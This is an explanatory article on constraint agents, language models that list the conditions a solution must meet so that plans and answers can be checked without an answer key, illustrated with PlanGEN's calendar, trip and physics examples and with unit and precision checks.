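# Constraint agents for verifying language-model solutions to planning and reasoning problems

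## What a constraint agent does

A constraint agent is a language model that reads a problem and lists the conditions any correct solution must meet. It runs separately from the model that solves the problem. A program or another model can then check a proposed solution against the list, without a reference answer. The name and basic design come from *PlanGEN* by Parmar, Liu and colleagues (2025), a system from Google and Arizona State University. It handles planning tasks, such as arranging meetings and trips, and hard questions in science, mathematics and finance. Later systems turn the conditions into program code or solver input.

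### Scoring against a stored answer

In most tests of language models, someone writes a question and works out a reference answer, and a short program compares each model's final answer with it. Developers also train models this way, rewarding the responses that match. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such automatic checks, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say the method appeals because the comparison takes little computation and needs no human annotation.

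The comparison can still go wrong. A checker that matches text may reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct; these had been rejected most often because they differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. Better matching software can fix much of this, but not errors in the key itself. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports that a review of FrontierMath, a well-known set of hard mathematics problems, found errors in 42% of its 350 problems. The paper's own collection of 100 research-level questions, the work of 49 mathematicians, needed four more corrected answers after the main review. In three cases, the authors changed the key to the answer that a model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had given.

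A new problem has no answer key. Someone who asks a model to plan next week's trip, for example, has no correct plan to compare the answer with. In a more extreme case, *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Responses to these questions cannot be graded against a key because nobody knows the answers.

An answer key is also awkward to use when a question has many right answers. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe", which two people can answer correctly without naming any of the same cities. Benchmark writers tend to avoid this problem by choosing questions with one answer. Stump and colleagues required a "unique, well-defined, unguessable answer" and ruled out proofs. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark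 of trips, meetings and calendars described in plain English. The researchers added conditions to the trip and calendar problems so that each had only one solution, and counted a plan as correct only if its details matched a stored "golden plan".

The extra conditions did not always leave only one correct answer. In one of the benchmark's printed examples, Harold and Patrick need to meet for half an hour on a Monday between 9:00 and 17:00. Harold is free all day. Patrick is free from 9:30 to 10:30, 12:00 to 12:30, 13:30 to 14:00, 14:30 to 15:00 and 16:30 to 17:00. The stored answer is 9:30 to 10:00, but the meeting could equally well start at 10:00, 12:00, 13:30, 14:30 or 16:30, since nothing in the problem favours the earliest time. A model that proposes 16:30 therefore scores zero even though it has solved the problem.

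Amonkar, Le Bras and Zhang (2025), in *Natural Language Planning via Coding and Inference Scaling*, noticed that some of these problems have several solutions and judged it unfair to compare answers with the stored plan. Instead, they counted a plan as correct if it satisfied every constraint. They annotated a few problems by hand and had GPT-4.1 write out the constraints for the rest, which is in effect a constraint agent's job. They checked ten problems per task and found the constraints all correct.

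### One problem through PlanGEN

PlanGEN divides the work among agents, each of which is an off-the-shelf language model with its own written instructions, or prompt. The constraint agent receives the problem and produces a list of constraints. The verification agent receives the problem, the list and a candidate plan, and produces written feedback and a score. A selection agent chooses the search method used to generate the candidate plans.

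The constraint agent's prompt opens with a general instruction to extract every relevant constraint from the problem, followed by optional task-specific instructions on formatting and the kinds of constraint to look for. Parmar and colleagues named specific kinds for the three NATURAL PLAN tasks, gave formatting instructions for the financial questions, and used only the general instruction for science and mathematics. The verification agent's prompt stays the same for every task. Any information it needs about calendars or physics has to come from the problem or the constraint list, so a poor list leaves it with little else to rely on.

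Parmar and colleagues show the output of each stage for one calendar problem, in which Michelle, Steven and Jerry need to meet for one hour on Monday between 9:00 and 17:00.

| Time on Monday | Who is busy |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Steven and Jerry |
| 10:00–11:00 | Jerry |
| 11:00–12:00 | Michelle |
| 11:30–12:00 | Steven |
| 11:30–12:30 | Jerry |
| 13:00–14:30 | Jerry |
| 13:30–14:00 | Steven |
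| 15:30–16:00 | Steven and Jerry |
| 16:30–17:00 | Jerry |

The answer is easy to find by hand. Steven and Jerry are both busy until 9:30. From 10:00 to 12:30 somebody is always busy, first Jerry until 11:00, then Michelle until 12:00, then Jerry again. Jerry is also busy from 13:00 to 14:30, both men are busy from 15:30 to 16:00, and Jerry is busy again from 16:30 to 17:00. That leaves four gaps: 9:30 to 10:00, 12:30 to 13:00, 14:30 to 15:30 and 16:00 to 16:30. Only the gap from 14:30 to 15:30 is long enough for the one-hour meeting, so the meeting must start at 14:30.

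For this problem, the constraint agent requires that all three people attend and that the meeting last one unbroken hour, fall within working hours and avoid each person's busy times. The problem also states that a solution exists. The agent sensibly treats this as a guarantee about the problem rather than a constraint, since no proposed meeting time could violate it. The candidate plan identifies each person's free times, compares the three calendars and proposes 14:30 to 15:30. The verification agent gives it 95 out of 100, which is enough to pass.

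### Constraints as yes-or-no functions

Write *x* for the problem and *y* for a candidate solution. A constraint is a function *c*(*x*, *y*) that equals 1 if the solution meets the condition and 0 if it does not. A constraint set is the conjunction of all the constraints for one problem:

*C*(*x*, *y*) = *c*₁(*x*, *y*) ∧ *c*₂(*x*, *y*) ∧ … ∧ *c*ₙ(*x*, *y*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single 0 is enough to reject the candidate.

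A solution to the calendar problem is a start time *s* and an end time *e* for a meeting of all three people. The constraint *e* − *s* = 60 minutes fixes the meeting's length, and the constraints *s* ≥ 9:00 and *e* ≤ 17:00 keep it within working hours. Each busy block from *a* to *b* adds the constraint that *e* ≤ *a* or *s* ≥ *b*, so that the meeting ends before the block or starts after it. The table has eleven blocks, counting each person's separately, which makes fourteen constraints in all. The slot from 14:30 to 15:30 meets all fourteen. The slot from 9:30 to 10:30 fails only the constraint for Jerry's block from 10:00 to 11:00.

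Computer scientists call this a constraint satisfaction problem, which consists of a set of variables, the values each may take, and the conditions the values must jointly meet. Amonkar and colleagues write all three NATURAL PLAN tasks this way, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) argues that the tasks have more in common with constraint satisfaction than with planning proper. Calendar problems are useful here because a reader can check every step, but they are no longer much of a challenge for language models. In the same paper, GPT-5-mini solves 88% of them on its own.

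A constraint set can make two kinds of error. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes them using two sets: *S*\*, the truly acceptable solutions to a problem, and *Ŝ*, the solutions that a written checker accepts. A false acceptance is a wrong solution that passes the checks, so it is in *Ŝ* but not in *S*\*. A false rejection is a correct solution that fails them, so it is in *S*\* but not in *Ŝ*. An exact-match answer key is a checker whose *Ŝ* has one member. For Harold and Patrick, with meetings starting on the hour or half hour, it falsely rejects five of the six correct answers.

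Gupta and Joshi define the false-acceptance rate as the share of wrong solutions that pass and the false-rejection rate as the share of correct solutions that fail. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a checker that accepts everything has a false-rejection rate of zero. Both rates also depend on what counts as correct. If a correct solution needs sound reasoning as well as the right answer, then accepting a right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a false acceptance.

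If a constraint agent leaves out a condition, its constraint set becomes too lenient, whereas an answer key becomes too strict if its author leaves out a valid answer.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if every correct solution meets it, and sufficient if every solution that meets it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives oxygen as a necessary condition for human life. Oxygen isn't sufficient, because a planet can have plenty of it and no people. Each constraint in a set should be necessary, or the set may reject correct solutions. The constraints should also be sufficient together, or wrong solutions will get through.

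This makes a failed check much more informative than a passed one. A candidate that breaks a single necessary condition is wrong, but one that meets every listed condition may still break another that nobody listed. For example, if the list omits Jerry's block from 10:00 to 11:00, the impossible meeting from 9:30 to 10:30 passes, even though every remaining constraint is still necessary. Nie and colleagues likewise use automatic checks on unsolved questions mainly to rule out wrong answers before human experts look at the rest.

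Sudoku is close to an ideal case for a constraint agent. *S^3* (2026), a paper on search methods for language models, treats a completed grid as valid if and only if it satisfies 27 rules, one for each row, column and box, so checking it requires no answer key. However, a grid can satisfy all 27 rules and still overwrite one of the numbers printed in the puzzle. The scoring formula in *S^3* has a separate term for those clues.

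The other extreme is a condition that nothing can fail. *VerusEval* (2026), which evaluates formal specifications written by language models, points out that if the outcome a specification requires is always true, every program satisfies it, so a successful proof doesn't show that the program is correct. An empty constraint set has the same defect because every solution satisfies it.

Small differences in wording matter too. Amonkar and colleagues illustrate a busy hour from 10 to 11 with the condition "not (*s* ≥ 10 and *e* ≤ 11)". Read literally, this rules out a meeting inside the busy hour but permits one that only overlaps it, such as 9:30 to 10:30. The difference doesn't affect one-hour meetings that start on the hour, but it would let a wrong answer through in PlanGEN's problem, which has half-hour boundaries.

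A person's request can include hard requirements, preferences and objectives. A solution that violates a hard requirement is wrong. Meeting a preference makes a solution better but isn't needed for correctness, and an objective ranks solutions by some quantity, such as cost. The wording of a problem does not always make clear which of these is meant. In another NATURAL PLAN example, Gerald and Melissa need to meet for half an hour and "would like to meet at their earliest availability". They are both free at 9:30, at 11:00 and at several later times. Zheng and colleagues added such phrases to leave a single solution, so a meeting at 11:00 is wrong under their exact-match scoring, even though the phrase reads like a preference.

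Objectives are harder to express as yes-or-no constraints. In the benchmark's meeting tasks, the goal is to meet as many friends as possible in one day in San Francisco. This can be written as the constraint "no other feasible schedule includes more friends", but checking it means comparing the candidate with every alternative, which may be as much work as solving the problem. By contrast, checking that a schedule leaves enough driving time between two appointments takes one subtraction.

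### Wrong constraints, wrong checks, wrong solutions

Whether a solution passes or fails, there may be mistakes in the solution, the constraints, or the check of the solution against them. In PlanGEN's calendar example, the solution is correct, but the constraints and the check both contain mistakes.

The constraint agent mistakenly lists Jerry as busy from 15:30 to 17:00. In the problem, he is busy from 15:30 to 16:00 and from 16:30 to 17:00, so the list omits a free half hour. This doesn't affect a one-hour meeting, because the gap is too short for one and the list still accepts only the correct slot. For a half-hour meeting, the same constraint would wrongly rule out 16:00 to 16:30, when all three people are free.

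The verification agent's feedback contains two errors. It describes both 9:30 to 10:30 and 14:30 to 15:30 as viable, although the constraint list correctly has Jerry busy from 10:00. It also withholds a top score because the plan has not explicitly stated its final answer, but the plan's last line does state it. The correct solution still passes with a high score of 95, but readers can't tell from the score alone that part of the reasoning behind it is false.

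A sound proof checker can accept a wrong program when the specification is incomplete, as one case in *SWE-Proof* (2026) shows. The paper tests whether language models can resolve real software issues and provide a machine-checked proof that the repaired program meets a written specification. One specification treated two different errors as the same and left out the text the program had to return, so a program that returned the wrong text could still meet the specification and pass. All three judges who audited the specification rejected it and traced the problem to the missing text. *SWE-Proof* reports that specifications fail to capture what the issue requires about ten times as often as they rest on an unsound axiom, so a stricter proof checker would not prevent most of these failures.

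The distinction between a faulty solution and faulty constraints matters because PlanGEN uses the verification agent's comments to search for a better plan. Another attempt may well fix a faulty solution, but it can make the plan worse when the constraints are wrong. In the half-hour version of the calendar problem, a solver that kept revising until its plan satisfied every listed constraint would give up a valid 16:00 meeting to avoid a commitment Jerry does not have.

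## Extracting constraints from the problem statement

A problem statement contains more than requirements, so a constraint agent has to sort its contents before listing any constraints. One example from Parmar and colleagues is short enough to sort by hand. You are visiting San Francisco and arrive at Bayview at 9:00. Barbara will be at Golden Gate Park, 22 minutes away, from 8:00 to 11:30, and you would like to meet her for at least 90 minutes. The goal is to meet as many friends as possible, though the problem mentions only Barbara.

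The agent should first extract the given facts, here the arrival time and the travel time. A plan cannot violate these facts, but some constraints depend on them. The agent should then list the explicit requirements, that the meeting last 90 minutes and take place while Barbara is at the park. Next, it should add the implied requirements. For example, the meeting can't start before 9:22, which is not stated in the problem but follows from the arrival and travel times. The agent should put the objective on a separate line, since it ranks plans instead of ruling them out.

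The agent then splits compound requirements into atomic constraints, which state one requirement each, and records the words that justify each one.

| Constraint | Words that justify it |
|---|---|
| The meeting is at Golden Gate Park | "Barbara will be at Golden Gate Park" |
| It starts at 8:00 or later | "from 8:00AM" |
| It ends by 11:30 | "to 11:30AM" |
| It lasts at least 90 minutes | "a minimum of 90 minutes" |
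| It starts at 9:22 or later | "You arrive at Bayview at 9:00AM"; "Bayview to Golden Gate Park: 22" |

Together, these constraints allow a 90-minute meeting that starts any time from 9:22 to 10:00. The right-hand column lets a reader compare the list with the problem without solving it. If the agent can't fill in that column for a constraint, it has probably invented the constraint.

Some prompts require this link to the text. *InferPriv* (2026), a study of how AI assistants leak private information through inference, extracts planning constraints from stored statements about a user. Its prompt allows a constraint only if the statements directly support it, and bars inferences from medical conditions or general knowledge. This excludes guesses about the user's life, but read strictly, it would also exclude the 9:22 start, which depends on the general knowledge that nobody can be in two places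 at once. The prompt also requires each constraint to rule out at least one possible plan, which excludes conditions that every plan would satisfy.

The agent should do all this without seeing a candidate solution, or it may record the solution's choices as requirements. *MACI* (Chang, 2025), a proposal for planning with several agents, gives an example. A family is cooking Thanksgiving dinner, and someone must stay in the house while the turkey is in the oven. GPT-4o gave the job to Sarah, the host, and then kept that assignment fixed, overlooking the option of having Grandma watch the oven so that Sarah could drive. A separate agent given only the problem would have had no reason to replace "someone" with "Sarah". This example covers one model on one problem, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

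### Two extraction prompts

PlanGEN's general instruction is to extract "contextual details" as well as constraints, but it does not define a constraint or specify how much one item may contain. For Barbara's problem, the agent returned travel times, locations, her availability, the minimum duration, a required sequence of events and an objective. It sensibly added that the return journey was not needed and that, with only one friend, the objective was simply to determine whether a meeting was possible.

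The sequence item has "ends" where it should have "begins". It requires the visitor to travel, wait if they arrive before Barbara's availability "ends", and then meet her. Taken literally, a visitor who arrives at 9:22 must wait even though Barbara has been there since 8:00. The rest of the item is correct, so a judge who has to mark the whole item as met or unmet has no good answer.

*RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter prompt. The system carries out a written plan one step at a time and checks the results against constraints that a language model generates at the start. The prompt tells the model to list the explicit requirements and any implicit ones needed to interpret the problem correctly, with exactly one requirement per numbered item. The list may not include a solution, a schedule, or goals such as "maximize", and the model must output it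 without explanation.

Atomic constraints suit RunAgent because it selects the constraints relevant to the current step, checks them one at a time, and returns any violated constraint to the solver with a reason. If a constraint bundled five requirements, the solver would have to work out which one it had broken. The ban on solutions is also useful, because a constraint agent that wrote "the meeting starts at 14:30" would be acting as a second solver, and the check would only measure whether two models agreed.

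The prompt tells the model to split any requirement that contains "and" or "or", which is logically wrong for "or". Splitting at "and" is safe, since a solution that must meet A and B must meet each of them, but splitting at "or" turns alternatives into requirements that must all be met. For example, to avoid Jerry's block from 10:00 to 11:00, a meeting must end by 10:00 or start at 11:00 or later. As two separate constraints, these would require every meeting to do both, which is impossible. A capable model will probably avoid the problem by writing "the meeting does not overlap 10:00 to 11:00", even though the instruction as written calls for a split.

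The ban on goals causes trouble in problems where the goal decides which solutions are correct. Zheng and colleagues give a meeting problem with three friends. The stored solution meets John and Joseph but not Andrew, because Andrew's hours clash with Joseph's. Meeting any particular friend therefore can't be a hard constraint, but without the objective, a plan that meets nobody passes. Srivastava and colleagues did not test RunAgent on the meeting problems, saying that each has many correct answers, so their results do not show how much this matters. PlanGEN keeps the objective but lists it as a constraint, and a yes-or-no check can't determine whether a plan achieves it. Listing the objective separately from the constraints avoids both problems.

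PlanGEN's open prompt works unchanged on a physics question and leaves room for comments that help a human reader. RunAgent's prompt produces a list that a program can process item by item, but it bans explanations, so the agent has nowhere to quote its evidence. Neither prompt requires the agent to quote the words that justify each constraint. A short quotation after each constraint would add little length and still leave one requirement per item.

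### How the calendar list lost half an hour

PlanGEN's constraint list for Michelle, Steven and Jerry copies every busy block correctly except Jerry's last two. The agent merged these into one block from 15:30 to 17:00, overlooking the gap between them. It also added a note that this constraint ends with the working day, which is correct.

Merging is correct when two blocks touch. Zheng and colleagues filled the calendars with random half-hour meetings and combined those that ran back to back. Jerry's last two blocks are half an hour apart, so combining them changes the problem. In terms of the start *s* and the end *e*, the problem requires:

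(*e* ≤ 15:30 or *s* ≥ 16:00) and (*e* ≤ 16:30 or *s* ≥ 17:00)

The merged block requires:

*e* ≤ 15:30 or *s* ≥ 17:00

Any meeting that satisfies the merged condition also satisfies the original pair, so the mistake can't let a wrong answer through. It can only reject a correct meeting that fits between 16:00 and 16:30, and a one-hour meeting is too long to fit there.

If meetings start on the hour or half hour, a half-hour meeting could start at 9:30, 12:30, 14:30, 15:00 or 16:00, and the merged list would still allow four of these times. If Michelle also asked not to meet before 15:30, the only solution would be 16:00, and the merged list would reject every possible meeting. A solver could then revise its plan indefinitely without passing.

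PlanGEN's candidate plan correctly lists Jerry as free from 16:00 to 16:30, which contradicts the constraint list. This contradiction does not appear in the verification feedback that Parmar and colleagues print.

Either habit described above would have made this mistake easier to see. The agent could not have quoted "15:30 to 17:00" from the problem, because the phrase does not appear there. With one block per item, Jerry's list would have had five items instead of the problem's six, which a simple audit can catch.

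Srivastava and colleagues ran RunAgent on the same problem, and the same half hour is missing from their log, though in a different way. One step lists the times when all three people are free as 12:30 to 13:00 and 14:30 to 15:30, leaving out 9:30 to 10:00 and 16:00 to 16:30. RunAgent doesn't apply constraints to steps that only list options. Applying them would not have helped, because constraints can only rule out times that are already on the list. The final answer was still correct because both missing slots were too short for a one-hour meeting.

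### Fifteen days in a twelve-day trip

The calendar problem contains everything a solver needs, so the agent only has to copy it accurately. Trip problems also depend on an unstated convention. In PlanGEN's published example, a traveller wants to visit four European cities in 12 days, with 6 days in Budapest, 5 in Reykjavik, 2 in Milan and 2 in Porto. They want to meet friends in Reykjavik between days 6 and 10 and attend a wedding in Milan between days 10 and 11. Direct flights connect Budapest with Reykjavik, Reykjavik with Milan, Budapest with Milan, and Milan with Porto.

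The requested stays add up to 15 days. An agent that gives each day to one city will conclude that no plan can fit them into 12, and its constraint set will reject everything. The plan that Parmar and colleagues print does fit:

| City | Days requested | Days in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 6 | 1–6 |
| Reykjavik | 5 | 6–10 |
| Milan | 2 | 10–11 |
| Porto | 2 | 11–12 |

The traveller flies on days 6, 10 and 11, and each of those days counts for both the city they leave and the city they reach. For a trip to *n* cities with stays of *d*₁ to *d*ₙ days, the total length is therefore:

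*T* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ − (*n* − 1)

In this case that is 15 − 3 = 12. Once the agent has the right convention, the remaining constraints allow only the printed order. Porto connects only with Milan, so it must come first or last, next to Milan. If Porto came first, Milan would fall on days 2 and 3 and the traveller would miss the wedding. If the trip began in Reykjavik, that stay would end on day 5, before the friends arrive.

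Zheng and colleagues never state the convention in the problem text. Their standard prompt puts five solved examples before each new problem, from which a model can work out the convention. A constraint agent that reads only the problem has to infer it from the numbers. Day 10 falls within both the Reykjavik visit and the wedding, which suggests the convention, but "between" leaves some doubt about whether the traveller has to be in each city for the whole period.

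Models have failed to recognise that a flight day counts as a day in both cities. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both leading models in 2024, to look for errors in a correct 14-day plan for Helsinki, Barcelona and Florence. GPT-4 added up the stays, got 15 instead of 16, and rejected the plan because 15 is more than 14. Its "corrected" plan cut a day each from Helsinki and Florence, so the stays no longer matched the traveller's request. Gemini flagged day 5 as an error because it was both a day in Helsinki and a flight day. A more recent reasoning trace, printed in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026), contains the right idea only as a guess. For an 18-day trip to six cities with stays totalling 23 days, it raises the possibility that "some cities can be visited same day as flight".

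An agent could assume that the problem has a solution and choose whichever convention allows one. This works on a benchmark designed so that every problem is solvable. With a real traveller it is risky, because someone who asks for six days in Budapest may mean six full days. In that case the trip is impossible, and the helpful response is to say so or ask how they count days. Models may not ask. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models, including GPT-5, recognise conflicts between stated constraints far more reliably than they notice missing information. This suggests that a model is more likely to notice that 15 exceeds 12 than to notice that the request doesn't specify how to count days.

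### Facts supplied by the user

In RunAgent, the user can supply such conventions as "facts" before a run or add them after reading the log of a failed one. For trips, Srivastava and colleagues supply the rule that a day spent in two cities counts for both. Another fact is that a stay from day *x* to day *y* lasts *y* − *x* + 1 days, so the stay in Reykjavik from day 6 to day 10 lasts 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 days. With these two facts, a checker can confirm all four stays in PlanGEN's plan.

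Calendar problems also need conventions, although these are easier to overlook. The only valid slot for Michelle, Steven and Jerry, 14:30 to 15:30, starts when one of Jerry's busy periods ends and finishes when the next begins. A checker that counted both endpoints of a busy period as busy would reject this slot. RunAgent prevents this by including the facts that a busy period includes its start but not its end, and that nobody needs a break between meetings.

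RunAgent uses the facts only to decide whether a step needs checking and whether its output meets a constraint. It does not give them directly to the model that carries out the plan, and the extraction prompt has no separate place for them. Unless the user includes the convention in the problem, the constraint agent could still write "no two stays may share a day", and the checker would then have a constraint and a fact that contradict each other. Giving the facts to the constraint agent first would be a simple remedy.

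The problems remain hard even after the conventions are settled. On NATURAL PLAN's trip problems, RunAgent with GPT-4o scored 14.7%, compared with 3.1% for GPT-4o alone. PlanGEN with Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 41.6%, compared with 34.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. Srivastava and colleagues do not report how much of RunAgent's gain came from the facts. The approach also requires the user to know which convention is in doubt. That is easier for a researcher who has studied the benchmark than for someone planning a holiday.

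### Requirements nobody wrote down

Conventions about counting days are one kind of implicit constraint. *LRPLAN* (Karthikeyan, Dehlan et al., 2025) covers a broader range. It defines a constraint as explicit if the request states it, and implicit if the request omits it but the context makes it obvious. Its main test is TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans a trip from a database of flights, restaurants, accommodation and attractions. The request gives a budget and sometimes preferences, but the benchmark also applies unstated "commonsense" rules, such as not driving your own car to a city and then flying home without it.

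The researchers compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. On 180 requests, with no special method, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Type | Implicit constraints met | Explicit constraints met | Plans meeting every constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 84.9% | 41.7% | 3.9% |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 78.8% | 54.3% | 8.3% |
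| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 80.8% | 44.8% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 77.4% | 60.2% | 11.1% |

Karthikeyan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are better at explicit constraints and worse at implicit ones. The advantage on explicit constraints is large for both pairs of models. The weakness on implicit constraints is smaller, and most of it comes from a single rule, that a plan should not use the same restaurant twice. GPT-4o followed this rule in 95.0% of its plans and o3-mini in 48.9%. For the DeepSeek models, the figures were 80.0% and 57.2%. On the other six implicit rules in the paper's breakdown, o3-mini beat GPT-4o by at least ten points on two, matched it on one and did worse on three. These results are weak evidence that reasoning models generally lack common sense.

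The restaurant rule also shows how hard it can be to determine what a request implies. Many travellers would happily eat at the same restaurant twice. If a constraint agent leaves the rule out, it will accept plans that TravelPlanner counts as wrong, but if it includes the rule, it may reject plans that a real traveller would like. Another "commonsense" rule concerns the minimum number of nights at a particular property, which an agent can only learn from the property's own terms.

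To improve the results, Karthikeyan and colleagues had models study attempted solutions to ten training problems, each solution marked as a pass or a fail, and write down general lessons. An ordinary model then drafted each new plan using those lessons, and a reasoning model revised it. With the two DeepSeek models, 21.7% of plans met every constraint, compared with 12.8% for the best of the other systems tested.

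These lessons help a solver but would make poor constraints. One tells the planner to choose flights if they cost no more than 40% of the budget. As a constraint, this rule would have rejected a plan that passed every check in an example the model had learned from, where the traveller had $1,700 and the flights cost $820, or 48%. The request contains no such limit, so an agent that had to quote its source could not have listed it.

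All these figures describe models writing plans, and listing constraints may be easier. Only 30% of GPT-4o's plans stayed within budget, although the budget is a single number in the request that a constraint agent can copy. *PlanningBench* (2026) also suggests that listing is easier. Among the failed plans it analysed, wrong calculations or assignments were the main error in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the model, and omitted constraints in 4% to 20%. A separate list can help with the calculation errors, because it may include the requirement that the solver failed to meet. It does not help when the solver and the constraint agent both miss an implicit requirement.

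Language models can miss ordinary implicit constraints. In the Thanksgiving problem, Chang found that both GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model left out the time it takes to collect luggage. To catch these omissions, Chang adds an agent whose only job is to look for implicit constraints.

Some implicit requirements can't be found in the problem statement. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks, such as deleting old documents to free up space. The user doesn't mention backups, but would expect the agent to spare files that have none. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That figure overstates the difficulty of everyday requests, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. They also accepted a task only if its reviewers agreed unanimously, partly to ensure that its hidden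 requirements reflected shared expectations rather than one author's habits. In the deletion example, an agent has to look at the files to learn which ones have backups. A constraint agent that read only the request could at best write "do not delete files without a backup" and leave the checker to find out which files those are.

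## Writing testable requirements for timing, units, precision and justification

A constraint can be faithful to the problem and still be impossible to check. "Allow enough time to travel" is a fair reading of the San Francisco problem, but one checker might require ten spare minutes and another none. A constraint is testable if any two checkers that apply it correctly to the same solution reach the same verdict. The constraint usually has to state what to measure, what limit the measurement must meet, and where to find the numbers.

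### Timing

For the meeting with Barbara, PlanGEN's constraint agent listed the times but left the checker to combine them. If the meeting starts at *s* and ends at *e*, the testable conditions are *s* ≥ 9:22 (arrival time plus travel time), *e* − *s* ≥ 90 minutes and *e* ≤ 11:30. The plan that Parmar and colleagues print meets all three, running from 9:22 to 10:52. It starts at the earliest possible minute and lasts exactly as long as required, so a checker that used > instead of ≥ would wrongly reject it.

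Language models are less reliable on close comparisons like these, which is a good reason to do the comparison in code. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare lengths such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and found that accuracy fell as the two values got closer.

The code needs the arrival and travel times from the problem, and the meeting's start and end times from the plan. If a plan gives only "meet Barbara for 90 minutes in the morning", the code has no start or end time to test, so the constraint set should also require explicit times. On a day with several friends, each journey adds a condition of the same form. If the visitor leaves friend *i* to meet friend *j*, then *s*ⱼ ≥ *e*ᵢ + *t*ᵢⱼ, where *t*ᵢⱼ is the travel time from *i* to *j*.

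The direction of travel matters because the journey from Bayview to Golden Gate Park takes 22 minutes and the return takes 23. A solver that used the return time by mistake would start the meeting at 9:23 and still pass the timing check. The mistake is harmless here, but if the meeting had to last 128 minutes, it would have to start at 9:22, and the same mistake would make it seem impossible. A schedule can therefore pass a timing check even if the solver made a mistake in working it out.

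### Units

Parmar and colleagues also print a constraint list for a physics question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the solver has to choose an energy difference large enough to tell the two levels clearly apart. The options are:

- A: 10⁻¹¹ eV
- B: 10⁻⁸ eV
- C: 10⁻⁹ eV
- D: 10⁻⁴ eV

An electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy equal to about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The energy of a short-lived state has a spread, or width, of about ħ/τ, where τ is the state's lifetime and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 6.582 × 10⁻¹⁶ eV s. Two levels are distinguishable only if the gap between them is larger than their widths.

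The constraint agent requires "consistent units" and a clear statement of which units the solver has chosen. This is sensible but doesn't specify what a checker should compare. A narrower, more testable requirement is that any two quantities the solver compares must be of the same kind and in the same unit at that point.

A dimensional check tests the first condition. It writes each quantity as powers of base units such as kilograms, metres and seconds, and compares the powers. The units of ħ are kg m² s⁻¹, so dividing by the lifetime gives kg m² s⁻², the required units of energy. If a solver multiplied by the lifetime instead, the result would be in kg m² and the check would fail. *AI Buckingham* (2026) uses a similar check in a system for finding scaling laws in physical data. A language model proposes the powers for each quantity, and the system compares them one by one with documented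 records, allowing up to two revisions.

The second condition requires a unit conversion. The worked example at the end of PlanGEN's constraint list uses joules and seconds, but the options are in electronvolts. With the example's numbers, the threshold is 1.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules. A solver who compared the numbers without converting them would conclude that all four options exceed the threshold, since even 10⁻¹¹ is far larger than 10⁻²⁶. A dimensional check would not catch this mistake, because joules and electronvolts both measure energy. A better constraint would be "convert the threshold to electronvolts before comparing it with the options".

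Models make conversion errors. *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) tested several models on the same quantities written in different ways. On unit conversions, Mistral Small 4 gave 301 answers that were still wrong after the researchers allowed for differences in format, and 265 of them were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026) describes a subtler error. A graph showed the square of the quantity the researchers wanted, and sometimes the model and the software both took the square root, while other times neither did. Either way, a correct reading ended up wrong by a factor of about 10⁸. The model now reports the plotted value and names the plotted quantity, and the software converts it once. The software also checks that the value is a plausible size for that quantity, in case the model has already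 converted it.

To test units, a checker needs the unit of every number and a table of conversions. It also has to read numbers in different notations. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, a strict format check accepted only 17 of 1,000 answers that GPT-OSS-20B wrote in scientific notation, although 988 had the right value. Some benchmarks avoid the difficulty by dropping units. *NuclearQAv2* (2026), a set of questions on nuclear science, requires answers to be numbers without units, so its grading can't show whether a model could identify the unit of its answer.

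Even a complete unit check misses errors that leave the units unchanged, such as confusing two quantities that have the same dimensions. For this reason, *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a test of the calculations that hospital physicists make, treats grays and sieverts as different quantities. Both are joules per kilogram, but the gray measures the energy that tissue absorbs and the sievert adjusts for biological harm. PlanGEN's list uses Δ*E* for both the difference between the two energy levels and the uncertainty in energy, and a unit check can't separate them because both are energies. A value can also have correct units and still be unrealistic. *Infinite Problem Generator* (2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates at 20 times the strength of gravity.

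### Precision

The list's precision constraint requires "sufficient numerical precision" and adds, "Define the acceptable level of precision," so the checker has to set the level. The example at the end of the list sets it at four significant figures or more, but fails to meet that standard because it gives ħ as 1.054 × 10⁻³⁴ J s. The value is 1.05457 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, which rounds to 1.055 × 10⁻³⁴ J s.

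Four significant figures are also far more than the question needs. The problem gives the lifetimes only as powers of ten, and the nearest options on either side of the threshold are 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴ eV. For the shorter lifetime, ħ/τ is 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ eV. A solver could be off by a factor of ten in either direction and still choose D. An agent that looked at the options could have written "calculate the threshold to one significant figure", which is easy to test and strict enough.

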